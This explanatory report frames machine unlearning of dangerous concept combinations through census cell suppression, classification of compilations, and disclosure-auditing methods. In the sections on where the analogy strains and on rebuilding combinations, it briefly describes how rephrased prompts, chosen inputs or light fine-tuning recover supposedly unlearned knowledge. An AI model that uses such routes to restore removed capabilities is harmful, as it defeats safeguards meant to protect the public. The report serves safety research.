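# Removing dangerous combinations from an AI model without distorting its broader knowledge: the census cell-suppression approach

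## The problem, and the census method used to frame it

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. Most requests for it concern material that is unwelcome in itself, such as a private individual's address or the text of a copyrighted book. Requests are harder to meet when the knowledge is harmless in its parts and objectionable only in combination. For example, a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions, should be able to draw children, wine, and people drinking, but its developer may want it never to draw children drinking wine. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce the problem, which they call concept combination erasing.

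The developer cannot meet this request by removing children or wine from the model, because picture books need images of children and restaurant menus need images of wine. Nie and colleagues add that the same theme, underage drinking, also arises from "boys drink beer" and many other phrasings, and that no established list of risky combinations exists. A model's knowledge of a combination is also entangled with its knowledge of the individual concepts, so training it not to draw the combination tends to damage its ability to draw those concepts separately. The paper defines a combination *m* as a conjunction of concepts, *m* = *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ … ∧ *c*ₖ, and a theme *d* as a label that many such conjunctions can share. The developer has to make the model much less likely to produce images with theme *d* while keeping its ability to draw every other theme nearly intact.

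Statistical agencies have worked on a similar problem for decades. They publish tables of business figures with row and column totals, and sometimes one entry would reveal a single company's data. They hide that entry, keep the totals accurate, and hide a few more entries so that nobody can recover the first by subtraction. This method, called cell suppression, is a useful frame for unlearning because the agencies have had to spell out which entry is sensitive, what the rest of the table reveals about it, what else must be hidden, and how much information the public loses.

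### Weights, forget sets and retain sets

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeating the same steps many times: give the model an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's knowledge of wine, for example, depends on many weights that also serve other purposes, so a developer cannot delete it like a row in a database.

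*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to pose the task. The developer divides the training data into what is usually called the forget set, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set, which is everything else. Ideally, the result would be the same model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. But retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, and outside auditors rarely have access to the data. For large language models, which generate text, Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve all other content.

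The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set by adjusting the weights at each step to make the unwanted text less likely. Qiu and colleagues report that simple methods like this often impair a model's general ability, since most of the words in a forget-set text have nothing to do with the knowledge the developer wants to remove. To limit this damage, developers commonly train on the retain set at the same time.

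This way of posing the task suits a person's records but fits a dangerous combination rather badly. A model can draw children with wine even if no picture in its training data shows them together, because it has learned to combine things. In an example from Nie and colleagues, an image model that has unlearned "Superman" can still produce a Superman-like figure when asked for a male in blue tights and a red cape. Deleting every picture of Superman from the training data would not obviously help. The forget set for a combination therefore only samples what the model is able to produce, and the unlearning has to extend to cases outside that sample.

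Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, similarly distinguish removing data from controlling capabilities. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a privacy request identifies specific data points. They are much less hopeful about unlearning knowledge of chemistry, biology or computer security, where the same information has both good and harmful uses.

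### How an agency hides a number

A table of business statistics consists of sums. One cell might hold the turnover of all mining companies in a region, and the margins hold the totals across regions or industries. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of an online handbook on disclosure control, uses mining companies to show how such a sum can reveal one company's figure. If company A is the only one in the region, the cell is A's turnover, and a nearby competitor will know that. If there are two companies, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. Even with 51 companies, if A accounts for 99 percent of the turnover, the sum is a close estimate of A's figure. Agencies apply numerical rules to find such cells.

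Primary suppression means hiding a cell because of its own content. The US Census Bureau prints the letter D, for disclosure, in place of the number. This achieves very little in a table with totals. SDCTools gives the example of an economic sector with a published production of 56,600 million euros and three subsectors, one of them hidden. The other two are published as 47,600 and 8,002, so anyone can work out that the hidden figure is 56,600 – 47,600 – 8,002 = 998. If the agency also hides the 8,002, the reader learns only that the two missing figures add up to 9,000. Hiding this extra cell, which is harmless in itself, is called complementary suppression.

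With totals in both directions, one extra cell is no longer enough, because the column totals reveal what the row totals conceal. Take a small invented table of sales in which a single company accounts for all mining in the South:

| | Mining | Printing | Fishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | D | 50 | D | 80 |
| South | D | 19 | D | 49 |
| East | 17 | 32 | 12 | 61 |
| Total | 45 | 101 | 44 | 190 |

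Only the South's mining figure is sensitive. The other three Ds are there because each affected row and each affected column needs at least two unknowns. Mining in the North and the South must add up to 28, and mining and fishing in the South to 30, but no amount of subtraction pins any of the four down. Assuming that sales cannot be negative, a reader can place the company's figure somewhere between 0 and 28. (It is 8.)

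Withholding three harmless numbers to protect one is a noticeable loss. The agency could avoid it by dropping the totals, but then, as SDCTools points out for the three subsectors, users would lose the figure for the whole sector, which is usually the one they want. Complementary suppression lets the agency keep publishing the totals. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* states that suppression leaves the higher-level totals and all the unsuppressed cells unchanged.

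### The Economic Census

The best-documented use of the method is in the US Economic Census, which the Census Bureau conducts in years ending in 2 and 7. The Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology* lists nineteen sectors, from mining to hotels and restaurants. The law requires businesses to respond, and in return it forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would identify what a particular business reported.

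McKenna (2019), in *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance*, traces how the Bureau has kept that promise. State tables from 1905 appear to group places with little data as "all other states". By 1930 the Bureau generally published figures for industries with three or more establishments, unless one was so dominant that the total would roughly reveal its business. Clerks could manage that for small tables. The first large-scale automated suppression based on mathematical theory came with the 1977 census. The program handled one two-dimensional table at a time and measured the loss to the public by the number of hidden cells, so hiding a huge number counted the same as hiding a tiny one.

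In 1987 Larry Cox and Brian Greenberg proposed treating a table as a network, in which quantities flow from totals to cells, and using an optimization program to find the set of complementary suppressions that loses the least information. Around then the Bureau also began measuring this loss by the total value of the hidden cells instead of their number. In 1992, fifteen years after the first automated run, Laura Zayatz wrote the first independent audit program. It calculated the lowest and highest value each hidden cell could have, given everything published, and listed the cells whose range was too narrow. Staff then added further suppressions by hand.

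McKenna describes two errors in the procedure. Undersuppression leaves a sensitive cell with less protection than it needs, and oversuppression hides cells for no benefit. Faster software reduced both in the 2007 census, and by 2010 their rates were very small. Changes for 2017 improved the protection of companies whose establishments are scattered over several cells, and let the program process linked tables as a group. The Bureau wants to eliminate both errors, but McKenna doubts that perfect solutions will ever be found for a publication of this size. A developer can make similar errors in unlearning, by removing too little to make the model safe or so much that the model gets worse with no gain in safety.

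For the 2017 census, the Census Bureau used both suppression and noise infusion, which adds small random changes to the data. In 2019 McKenna described the Bureau as moving toward mathematically formal versions of noise infusion. But the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in force since June 4, 2026, bans noise. The order makes coarsening (rounding, grouping, ranges) the preferred method and permits suppression as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), suppression already protects most of its economic indicators, which will continue unchanged, while one set of business data, County Business Patterns, needs a replacement for noise.

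The Association of Public Data Users (APDU), which represents people who rely on these statistics, objects to the order. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) describes the two surviving methods as among the oldest and crudest, and warns that usable figures for rural areas and neighborhoods may disappear. This is a fair criticism of suppression itself as well as of the order, because suppression protects people by publishing less, and the losses are greatest in places that had the least data to begin with.

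### The two problems side by side

In the wine example, the table would have a row for each kind of person a model can draw and a column for each possible drink. The terms then correspond as follows.

| Census table | AI model | Wine example |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | One combination the model can handle | Children drinking wine |
| Margin | General competence with one part across all its uses | Drawing children at all, or wine at all |
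| Primary suppression | Removal of the dangerous combination | The model stops drawing children with wine |
| Complementary suppression | Removal of supporting facts, harmless in themselves, that would give the combination back | Children holding stemmed glasses of dark grape juice |
| Information loss | Collateral distortion, damage to knowledge the developer meant to keep | Worse pictures of children, or of wine |

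The most important part of the comparison is the margin, the totals that must stay correct when a cell is hidden. Many crude fixes would stop the unwanted picture but destroy a total. A model that can no longer draw children, for example, has lost a whole row to hide one cell. Newcomers are most likely to miss complementary suppression, which means hiding other cells so that the first can't be worked out from the totals. A developer who asks the model for the forbidden picture, gets something else and declares the job finished is like a clerk who replaces only one cell with a D, which leaves readers able to recover the number by subtraction.

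Two of the matches are looser than they appear in the table. The Bureau withholds a number from publication but keeps it in its files, whereas a model has no separate place to keep what is withheld, so the removal has to happen in the same weights that produce the answers. Losses are also harder to notice in a model. Anyone can see the D that marks a withheld number, but a damaged competence yields output that looks ordinary and is somewhat worse, and the developer may not notice until a user complains.

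This report uses the census method to frame unlearning, but the two literatures developed separately. Unlearning researchers do not appear to have used cell suppression, primary or complementary, and the existing links between the fields involve other branches of disclosure control. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, who has long worked on protecting statistical data, co-authored a survey of unlearning methods with Blanco-Justicia, *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024). He also worked with Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), who train language models on text protected by differential privacy, a formal kind of noise, so that later unlearning carries a guarantee against disclosure and takes about half the computation of retraining. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) cites a report on privacy methods for the 2020 Census alongside unlearning papers.

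The closest approach is *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which borrows k-anonymity, a standard under which an attacker has at most a 1 in *k* chance of linking a record to the right person. The developer first trains a model on an anonymized version of the data and keeps a copy. When somebody asks to be forgotten, the developer continues training that copy on the retained data only. The proof assumes "no known dependencies between the forgotten and retained data". That may be reasonable when deleting one customer's record, but for a dangerous combination it excludes the problem that complementary suppression exists to address, which is that the retained data depend on the removed data.

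### Where the analogy strains

In a table, the total exactly equals the sum of the cells, and the rest of the method depends on this. It lets an attacker compute a hidden cell and the Bureau compute how well a cell is protected. A model's competences do not add up like this. Skill at drawing children is not the sum of skill at drawing children with milk, children with bicycles and so on, and removing one combination can weaken its neighbors. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) shows that erasing a concept from an image model has side effects. The Bureau keeps its margins accurate by leaving them unchanged. A developer has to change the weights, then measure the effect on the model's margins, its broader skills, and hope the measurements covered the right places. However, because competences do not add up exactly, an attacker cannot recover a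 removed combination by subtraction and can infer only a likelihood from the model.

A model can also reconstruct what the developer removed, whereas recovering a number suppressed in a printed table requires a person to do the arithmetic. Barez and colleagues argue that even after a model has successfully unlearned particular chemical synthesis routes, it may regain the ability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. They add that removing one route could lead a model to another that uses different materials. They do not test this argument, but image models provide a small, harmless example. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a model from which a standard erasure method had removed the style of Van Gogh. The prompt "A painting of starry night" brought the style back, even though it does not name the painter.

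Census attackers also use outside knowledge, like the mining company that subtracts its own turnover. But their inferences are sums and differences over a known set of cells, so software can check them. Nobody can list every inference a capable model could make, and a more capable model will be able to make more.

The number of questions also matters. Because the Bureau decides what to publish, an audit can in principle test each hidden cell against everything published. In practice this is already hard. The data for a whole Economic Census are too large for one run of the software, so staff process them in parts and carry suppressions from one part to the next. When the industry classification changed in 1997, users wanted tables linking the old categories to the new. McKenna reports that the Bureau could produce them only for very large areas, and even there it hid more than it needed to.

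A model's user has no such limit on what they can read. They can rephrase a request, break it into innocent pieces, or try a thousand variants overnight. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which carefully chosen inputs extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge from language models, and others in which a little further training restored it. Further training requires the weights or a service for retraining the model, so it matters most for models that anyone can download. Anyone with an account can try different inputs, and a developer testing an unlearned model can try only a sample of the questions its users might ask.

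## Deciding which combinations to remove

Before an agency can hide a cell, it has to decide which cells are sensitive. For business tables, it uses a formula. In the formulas below, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on are the companies' contributions to a cell, from largest to smallest, and *X* is the cell's total. SDCTools gives the three most common rules.

| Rule | A cell is sensitive when | In words |
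|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | number of contributors < *n* | Too few companies contribute (*n* is usually 3) |
| (*n*, *k*) dominance | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) · *X* | The *n* largest companies make up more than *k* percent of the total |
| *p*% rule | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) · *x*₁ | Everyone but the top two adds up to less than *p* percent of the largest company's figure |

The minimum frequency rule prevents only exact disclosure. The dominance and *p*% rules are meant to prevent close estimates as well, but a badly chosen dominance rule can still allow them. For example, a cell might total 100,000, with 50,000 from company A, 49,000 from company B and 1,000 from a few small firms. Under a (1,90) rule the cell is safe, because A contributes only half of the total and the limit is 90 percent. But B can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that A's figure is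 at most 51,000, which is within 2 percent of the truth.

The *p*% rule accounts for B's subtraction by treating a cell as safe only if B's estimate is too high by at least *p* percent of A's true figure. With *p* set to 10, the small firms would together have to contribute at least 5,000. They contribute 1,000, so the agency hides the cell.

A dominance rule that counts the top two companies would also catch this case, but SDCTools advises against it because it hides too much. For example, suppose a cell totals 110,000, of which company A contributes 52,000 and company B 50,000. B's estimate of A's contribution is 60,000, about 15 percent too high, so the cell passes the *p*% rule at 10 percent, but it fails the matching two-company dominance rule.

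The same total can be safe to show a stranger and unsafe to show a competitor, so an agency has to assume something about what its readers already know. There is no obvious limit to how much it should assume. A financial adviser to three of the four companies in a cell could work out the fourth company's figure. If 99 of a cell's 100 companies are on the stock market and publish their accounts, anybody can work out the last one's. SDCTools discusses whether an agency should therefore treat every cell with fewer than 101 companies as unsafe, but recommends that agencies normally keep the minimum at three, since they can't know how many figures an outsider has pooled.

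SDCTools also says that agencies must keep *k* and *p* secret, and the 110,000 cell shows why. If B knows that *p* is 10, B can infer from the cell's publication that it passed the rule, so *X* − *x*₂ is at least 1.1 times *x*₁. B can then divide its estimate of 60,000 by 1.1 to get a ceiling of 54,545 for A's figure. This reduces B's error from 15 percent to 5, below the 10 percent that the rule was supposed to guarantee.

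### Subjects, facts or combinations

A developer has no such formula and no agreed list of dangerous combinations. The developer first has to decide what kind of thing to remove.

One option is to remove a whole subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry, together with a method for unlearning that knowledge. The researchers wanted a model that could no longer answer questions about making anthrax but could still answer questions about growing yeast. They aimed to lower the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions while keeping its scores on general tests. They deliberately did not use the test questions for unlearning, because they wanted to remove a whole range of knowledge using only limited samples of it.

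They did not unlearn chemistry. They thought the chemistry questions were useful for measuring hazards, but were less sure that the safety gained by unlearning the subject would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. This option has that problem in general, because lowering a model's competence in a subject is, in census terms, changing a margin to hide some of its cells.

WMDP nevertheless became the standard test for work on hazardous knowledge, and it was still the standard in 2026. That year, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) used it to compare unlearning methods on four small open models. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a model scored high only if it both forgot the hazardous material and kept its general knowledge. RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP work, raised one model's score from 0.28 to 0.40 and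 changed the other three by at most 0.01. The paper's new method scored highest on three of the models but zero on the fourth. So even with an agreed test, removing a subject cleanly is hard. WMDP is also a poor measure of whether a dangerous combination has been removed, since a model might fail many separate questions and still be able to join two harmless facts into something dangerous.

A developer can instead list single facts to remove. TOFU, the usual benchmark for this, tests whether a model can forget profiles of invented people. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain why such lists do not extend to broader aims. A developer can train a new model without a particular scientific paper. But an idea like "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that the model has learned across many documents, and they see no obvious way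 to turn removing it into a task for an algorithm. For dangerous combinations, a list of dangerous facts would be empty, because each part is harmless on its own.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training data and "unlearning" for removing a behavior that the developer knows only from examples. Removing a dangerous combination is unlearning in this sense. The paper argues that researchers who confuse unlearning with untraining end up with the wrong baselines and expectations.

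The remaining option is to name combinations and protect their parts. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for language models, does something close to this. It starts from dual-use concepts, such as blockchain or computer security techniques, whose danger depends on context, intent and what else they are combined with. It pairs harmful uses of each concept (the forget set) with benign ones (the retain set), and the concept itself stays in the model.

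For image models, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also sorts the concepts that tend to appear alongside the target into those to remove and those to keep. In "a photo of a nude person", nudity is the target, "naked" should be removed with it, and "person" should stay. The paper found that existing methods often erase harmless related concepts too, such as stars and freshwater. A request to remove a combination is therefore incomplete unless it also names the related concepts to keep.

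This option fits the problem best, but users may be able to rebuild a removed combination from the parts that remain. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that knows six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, while a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer removes the tiger perfectly. The model still knows "big" and "striped", because it needs them for the zebra, and it still knows what a cat is. Any user who describes a tiger in the prompt can get the model to reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but it would also damage the model's concept of a zebra. Since nobody can foresee every inference a model could make, any list of named combinations is likely to have gaps.

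### A precedent in secrecy law

Governments have long had to decide whether harmless items can become secret when combined. In the United States, the rule is in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out how federal officials classify national security information. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still ties the implementing rules to this order. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information". To classify the relationship, an official must, among other things, be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure would do.

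This is close to what a developer wants from unlearning, because the combination becomes secret while the parts remain public. The second condition is especially useful because it rules out secrecy for a collection of documents that only saves readers the work of finding each one.

Not everyone accepts that such a rule can work. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at the US nuclear site Oak Ridge, argued against the practice under an earlier order. Quist objected that if the items are public, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. The argument relied on what nuclear officials called the keystone principle. If somebody cuts a secret picture into puzzle pieces, at least one piece must also be secret, or anyone can reassemble it.

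Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission that applies this idea to sums. A single shipping record might show a trivial quantity of material, but enough of them would reveal a significant total. The Commission's answer was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. Officials trying to protect secrets had arrived at very nearly the same method as complementary suppression.

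Part of Quist's argument doesn't apply to dangerous combinations. Quist assigns each unclassified item a damage of zero and concludes that any number of them must also add up to zero. But a combination is dangerous when its items do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. Quist partly concedes this by treating "associations" separately, since an item may be secret because of what it reveals next to another item. Quist also accepts that a compilation may be secret if an expert has added something substantive, such as a judgment about which data are reliable, but rejects secrecy for material that a clerk could have put together.

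Courts have disagreed on whether the government can withhold a collection of items that are unclassified individually. In 1976 a judge ordered the Defense Department to release a list of such report titles. In a case decided in 1982, a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial judge saw little point in withholding the full set, since different people could request the ratings one at a time, but the appeals court sided with the Army. The trial judge's objection also applies to a chatbot whose users can split one question into several.

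Quist also mentions a puzzle that classification officers had discussed without finding an answer. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, is a list of 23 secret? What about 498, or 499? A developer who decides that two facts are dangerous only in combination will face the same question whenever a user already has most of the information.

### The added-value test

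Following these precedents, a developer could ask how much each candidate combination adds for someone who already has the parts. The approach below is a proposal, not an established procedure.

Choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Give a group of people all the parts, along with the ordinary tools they would have anyway, such as a search engine, and record the share who succeed, *s*₀. Give a similar group the same things plus the model's knowledge of how the parts fit together, and record their share, *s*₁. The added value is

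*V* = *s*₁ − *s*₀.

If 4 people out of 20 succeed without the model's help and 5 out of 20 with it, *V* is 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. If 14 succeed with it, *V* is 0.5, and the model is supplying something the parts did not.

Statisticians use similar reasoning in the prior-posterior rule, which SDCTools describes as an extension of the *p*% rule. It takes account of what an insider could estimate before publication. Suppose that company B, in the 100,000 cell, already knows the small firms' combined 1,000 to within 50 percent. After publication, B can estimate A's figure by subtracting its own figure and its guess about the small firms from the cell total, and it will be off by at most 500, or 1 percent of A's figure. In general, if B can estimate the small firms' total to within *q* percent, the cell is sensitive when that total is less than *p*/*q* times A's figure, so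 the agency has to hide more when B is better informed beforehand.

Quist tells classifiers to assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released. That is the right reader for judging whether public facts reveal a secret. The comparison with the census needs care in the added-value test, because an expert can combine the parts without help and so may gain the least, while a beginner with the same parts may gain a great deal. A developer should therefore run the test with several kinds of user and base the decision on the largest gain.

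The test should also have a baseline, so that it doesn't count what people could work out without the model. In *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2020 Census found Maine to be 90 percent non-Hispanic White, so anyone who guesses this about a randomly chosen resident will be right nine times out of ten. They do not count this as a disclosure, because the guess doesn't depend on that resident's own answers. Likewise, if a textbook or another freely available model already explains a combination, removing it from one model achieves little.

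The test should record the time taken as well as the success rate, since a model may save time without making anything newly possible. Quist decided, by analogy with copyright and trade secret law, that a compilation shouldn't be secret merely because it took a lot of work. This seems too strict for models, because a person may finish a task that takes ten minutes with a chatbot even if they would have given up after a month in the library.

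The test suits knowledge that helps somebody do something, but it is almost no use for judging content that is objectionable in itself. Anybody with a photo editor can put a wine glass in a child's hand, so an image model adds little by this measure, but its developer may still have good reason to refuse. No experiment can settle that decision, because it is about what a product should make. In other cases the test gives a reason not to remove a combination. A warning not to mix two household cleaners links two products that are harmless separately and dangerous together, but the warning is usually on the label already, and a model that has lost it is less safe to ask about cleaning.

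### Who decides, and what mistakes cost

After measuring a gain, a developer still has to decide how much is too much. Hawes and colleagues, most of whom work at the Census Bureau, describe the same problem in statistics. If being 99.99999 percent certain of someone's answer counts as a disclosure, they ask, what about 99 percent, or 95, or a coin toss? There is typically no objective answer, so the agency has to choose. Hawes and colleagues recommend keeping this choice separate from evaluating how well a method works. For a model, that would mean experimenters estimate *V* and somebody accountable for the consequences sets the limit.

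Under the Obama administration's order on classified information, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing may make the original decision to classify information. They must take training every year, including in how to avoid classifying too much. People with authorized access may challenge a decision without fear of retribution, and an impartial official or panel must be available to review the challenge.

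The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), a manual on applying the order, directs staff to consult the explanation on a document classified by compilation when they reuse material from it, and forbids them to rely on "general rules" about broad classes of information. A developer could adopt both practices by recording, for each removal, what the combination adds and which parts must be kept. Removing an entire subject would be hard to justify in such a record.

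However, the record could not be fully public. Shumailov and colleagues note that when a model refuses a particular chemical recipe, a malicious user can learn from the refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. A published list of removed combinations would make this far easier. Agencies hide *p* for the same reason. But a developer who keeps the list entirely private is the only judge of its own choices, and it bears the losses from a worse product directly but only part of the losses from harm to strangers. Letting outside reviewers see the list in confidence would be a reasonable compromise.

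Reviewers will also disagree. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, it is not unusual for the CIA to overrule the State Department's decision to release a document. A single judgment can also spread widely. The article reports that in 2017, the last year with figures, federal agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply an earlier decision to new material. Unlearning would probably work similarly, with people choosing a few themes and software extending each choice to its many variants, for instance with a graph of equivalent concepts. A mistake about a theme would be repeated in every variant.

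Wrongly keeping a combination can do more or less damage than wrongly removing it. Let *r* be the chance that leaving a combination in the model leads to harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the size of the drawbacks of removal, including damage to nearby knowledge. If removal works, it is worthwhile when *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. When *H* is a hundred times *C*, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough to justify removal. When *H* is only slightly larger than *C*, the developer should be nearly certain that the harm would occur.

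Under the order on secrecy, by contrast, officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and they may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. The Knight First Amendment Institute complains that agencies classify too much anyway, which makes it harder for the public to judge what its government does. Quist adds that people stop respecting the rules once they see them applied to things that everyone already knows. Statistical agencies have also had to relax their rules. SDCTools reports that the usual rules would have hidden a very large part of foreign trade tables, so for those tables agencies protect only companies that ask for it.

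Mistakes also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The order lets officials reclassify information after an authorized release only if, among other conditions, they can get it back without drawing undue attention. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can leave a doubtful combination in, watch how people use the model, and replace it later. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them. So a doubtful combination might reasonably stay in the hosted model but be removed from the downloadable one.

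## Testing whether the totals reveal a hidden cell

An agency that has found a sensitive cell still has to check that hiding the cell conceals its value. The invented table below is small enough to check by hand. Its sensitive cell is the 9 in row 2, column 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 25 | **9** | 40 |
| Row 3 | 24 | 13 | 33 | 70 |
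| Total | 60 | 50 | 60 | 170 |

As in the earlier sales table, hiding only the 9 doesn't protect it, because readers can calculate 40 − 6 − 25 = 9. Hiding the 6 in the same row as well doesn't help, because the 9 is still the only gap in column 3, and 60 − 18 − 33 = 9. Even if the agency hides all of row 2, each column has only one gap, so readers can recover all three numbers.

### Bounds from the totals alone

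At the other extreme, the agency could publish the totals and none of the nine cells. No suppression pattern that keeps the totals can protect a cell better.

Let *x* be the hidden cell, *r* its row total, *c* its column total and *N* the grand total. Because no cell is negative, *x* cannot exceed *r* or *c*. The lower limit comes from the rest of the row. Whatever part of the row is not in this cell, *r* − *x*, has to fit into the other columns, whose totals add up to *N* − *c*. So *r* − *x* is at most *N* − *c*, which means that *x* is at least *r* + *c* − *N*. Together,

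max(0, *r* + *c* − *N*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*r*, *c*).

For the sensitive cell, *r* + *c* − *N* is 40 + 60 − 170 = −70, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 40, the smaller of 40 and 60. A reader who sees only the totals can tell only that the cell, which actually holds 9, is between 0 and 40. Both limits are possible values. For example, the rows (60, 0, 0), (0, 0, 40) and (0, 50, 20) have the right totals and put 40 in the sensitive cell.

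The lower limit matters when a row and a column are both large. If row 2 made up 140 of the 170 and column 3 still had 60, the cell where they meet would have to be at least 30, and suppressing cells could not hide that. *Disclosure Limitation Methods Based on Bounds for Large Contingency Tables* (Dobra, Erosheva and Fienberg, 2001) traces these limits to early papers by the mathematicians Bonferroni, Fréchet and Hoeffding, and calls them Fréchet bounds for short.

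### The interval for any pattern of hidden cells

An agency normally publishes most of the cells, and each one gives the reader more to work with. Suppose it hides the 9 together with the 6, the 18 and the 30, which form the corners of a rectangle. Writing *x*₂₃ for the cell in row 2, column 3, and so on, the reader can subtract the published cells from the totals and get four equations:

*x*₁₁ + *x*₁₃ = 48 (row 1)
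*x*₂₁ + *x*₂₃ = 15 (row 2)
*x*₁₁ + *x*₂₁ = 36 (column 1)
*x*₁₃ + *x*₂₃ = 27 (column 3)

These tie the other three cells to *x*₂₃ without fixing its value: *x*₂₁ = 15 − *x*₂₃, *x*₁₃ = 27 − *x*₂₃ and *x*₁₁ = 21 + *x*₂₃. Since *x*₂₁ cannot be negative, *x*₂₃ is at most 15, and it can be as low as 0. The feasibility interval is therefore 0 to 15, much narrower than the 0 to 40 that the totals alone allow.

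In a larger table, the agency finds the interval with two linear programs, which are calculations that make some quantity as small or as large as possible under conditions written as sums and inequalities. Let *R*ᵢ be what is left of row *i*'s total after subtracting its published cells, and *C*ⱼ the same for column *j*. The agency first minimizes and then maximizes *x*₂₃, subject to these conditions:

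- the hidden cells in each row *i* add up to *R*ᵢ;
- the hidden cells in each column *j* add up to *C*ⱼ;
- no hidden cell is negative.

The two answers are the ends of the interval. The agency then compares them with the protection it wants. Castro (2009), in *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data*, works through a table in which the hidden value is 40 and the interval runs from 20 to 68. If the agency wants the interval to cover at least 30 to 50, which is 10 in each direction, this pattern passes.

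A pattern can also fail by revealing too narrow a range for the hidden value. Zayatz (1992), in *Using Linear Programming Methodology for Disclosure Avoidance Purposes*, gives the example of a hidden value of 100 that needs 15 percent protection, so its interval must reach from 85 to 115. Hiding five other cells, each worth 5, keeps readers from finding the exact value by subtraction. But one of the five shares a column with only one other hidden cell, and those two add up to 10, so it must lie between 0 and 10. It also shares a row with the sensitive cell, and those two add up to 105, so the sensitive value must lie between 95 and 105. Hiding three more cells, each worth 12, widens the interval to between 83 and 117, which is enough.

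The linear programs can also include what readers know from elsewhere. In Castro's general version, the agency assumes any attacker knows a lower and an upper limit for every cell. Knowing such limits can undo the protection completely. Kao, in *Total Protection of Analytic Invariant Information in Cross Tabulated Tables*, describes two hidden cells that add up to 19. If readers know that neither can exceed 9.5, they can work out that both are exactly 9.5.

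### A graph test for exact disclosure

A faster way to find the cells that a reader can work out exactly is to draw a dot for each row and each column, then link the row and column of each hidden cell. In the rectangle pattern, the four links form a loop from row 2 to column 3, row 1, column 1, and back to row 2.

A hidden number on a loop can have more than one possible value. Raising the 9, lowering the 18, raising the 30 and lowering the 6, each by one, leaves every total the same. This works for longer loops too. Every link joins a row to a column, so a loop always has an even number of links and the increases and decreases can alternate all the way round.

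A link that lies on no loop is a bridge, because removing it splits its part of the network into two pieces. The reader can calculate the hidden cell by taking the piece that contains the cell's row, adding up the missing amounts in all of that piece's rows, and subtracting the missing amounts in all of its columns. Every other hidden cell in the piece is counted once in a row and once in a column, so it cancels out, leaving only the value of the cell. When the agency blanks out all of row 2, the links connect one row to three columns without forming a loop. All three links are bridges, so the reader can recover all three numbers.

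The test also catches exposed cells that would pass a simpler rule requiring at least two gaps in every affected row and column. Suppose a table has rows A to D and columns 1 to 4. The agency hides the four cells where rows A and B meet columns 1 and 2, the four where rows C and D meet columns 3 and 4, and a sensitive cell in row B, column 3. Every row and column now has two or three gaps. But the sensitive cell is the only hidden cell in rows A and B that lies outside columns 1 and 2, so the missing amounts in rows A and B, minus the missing amounts in columns 1 and 2, give its exact value.

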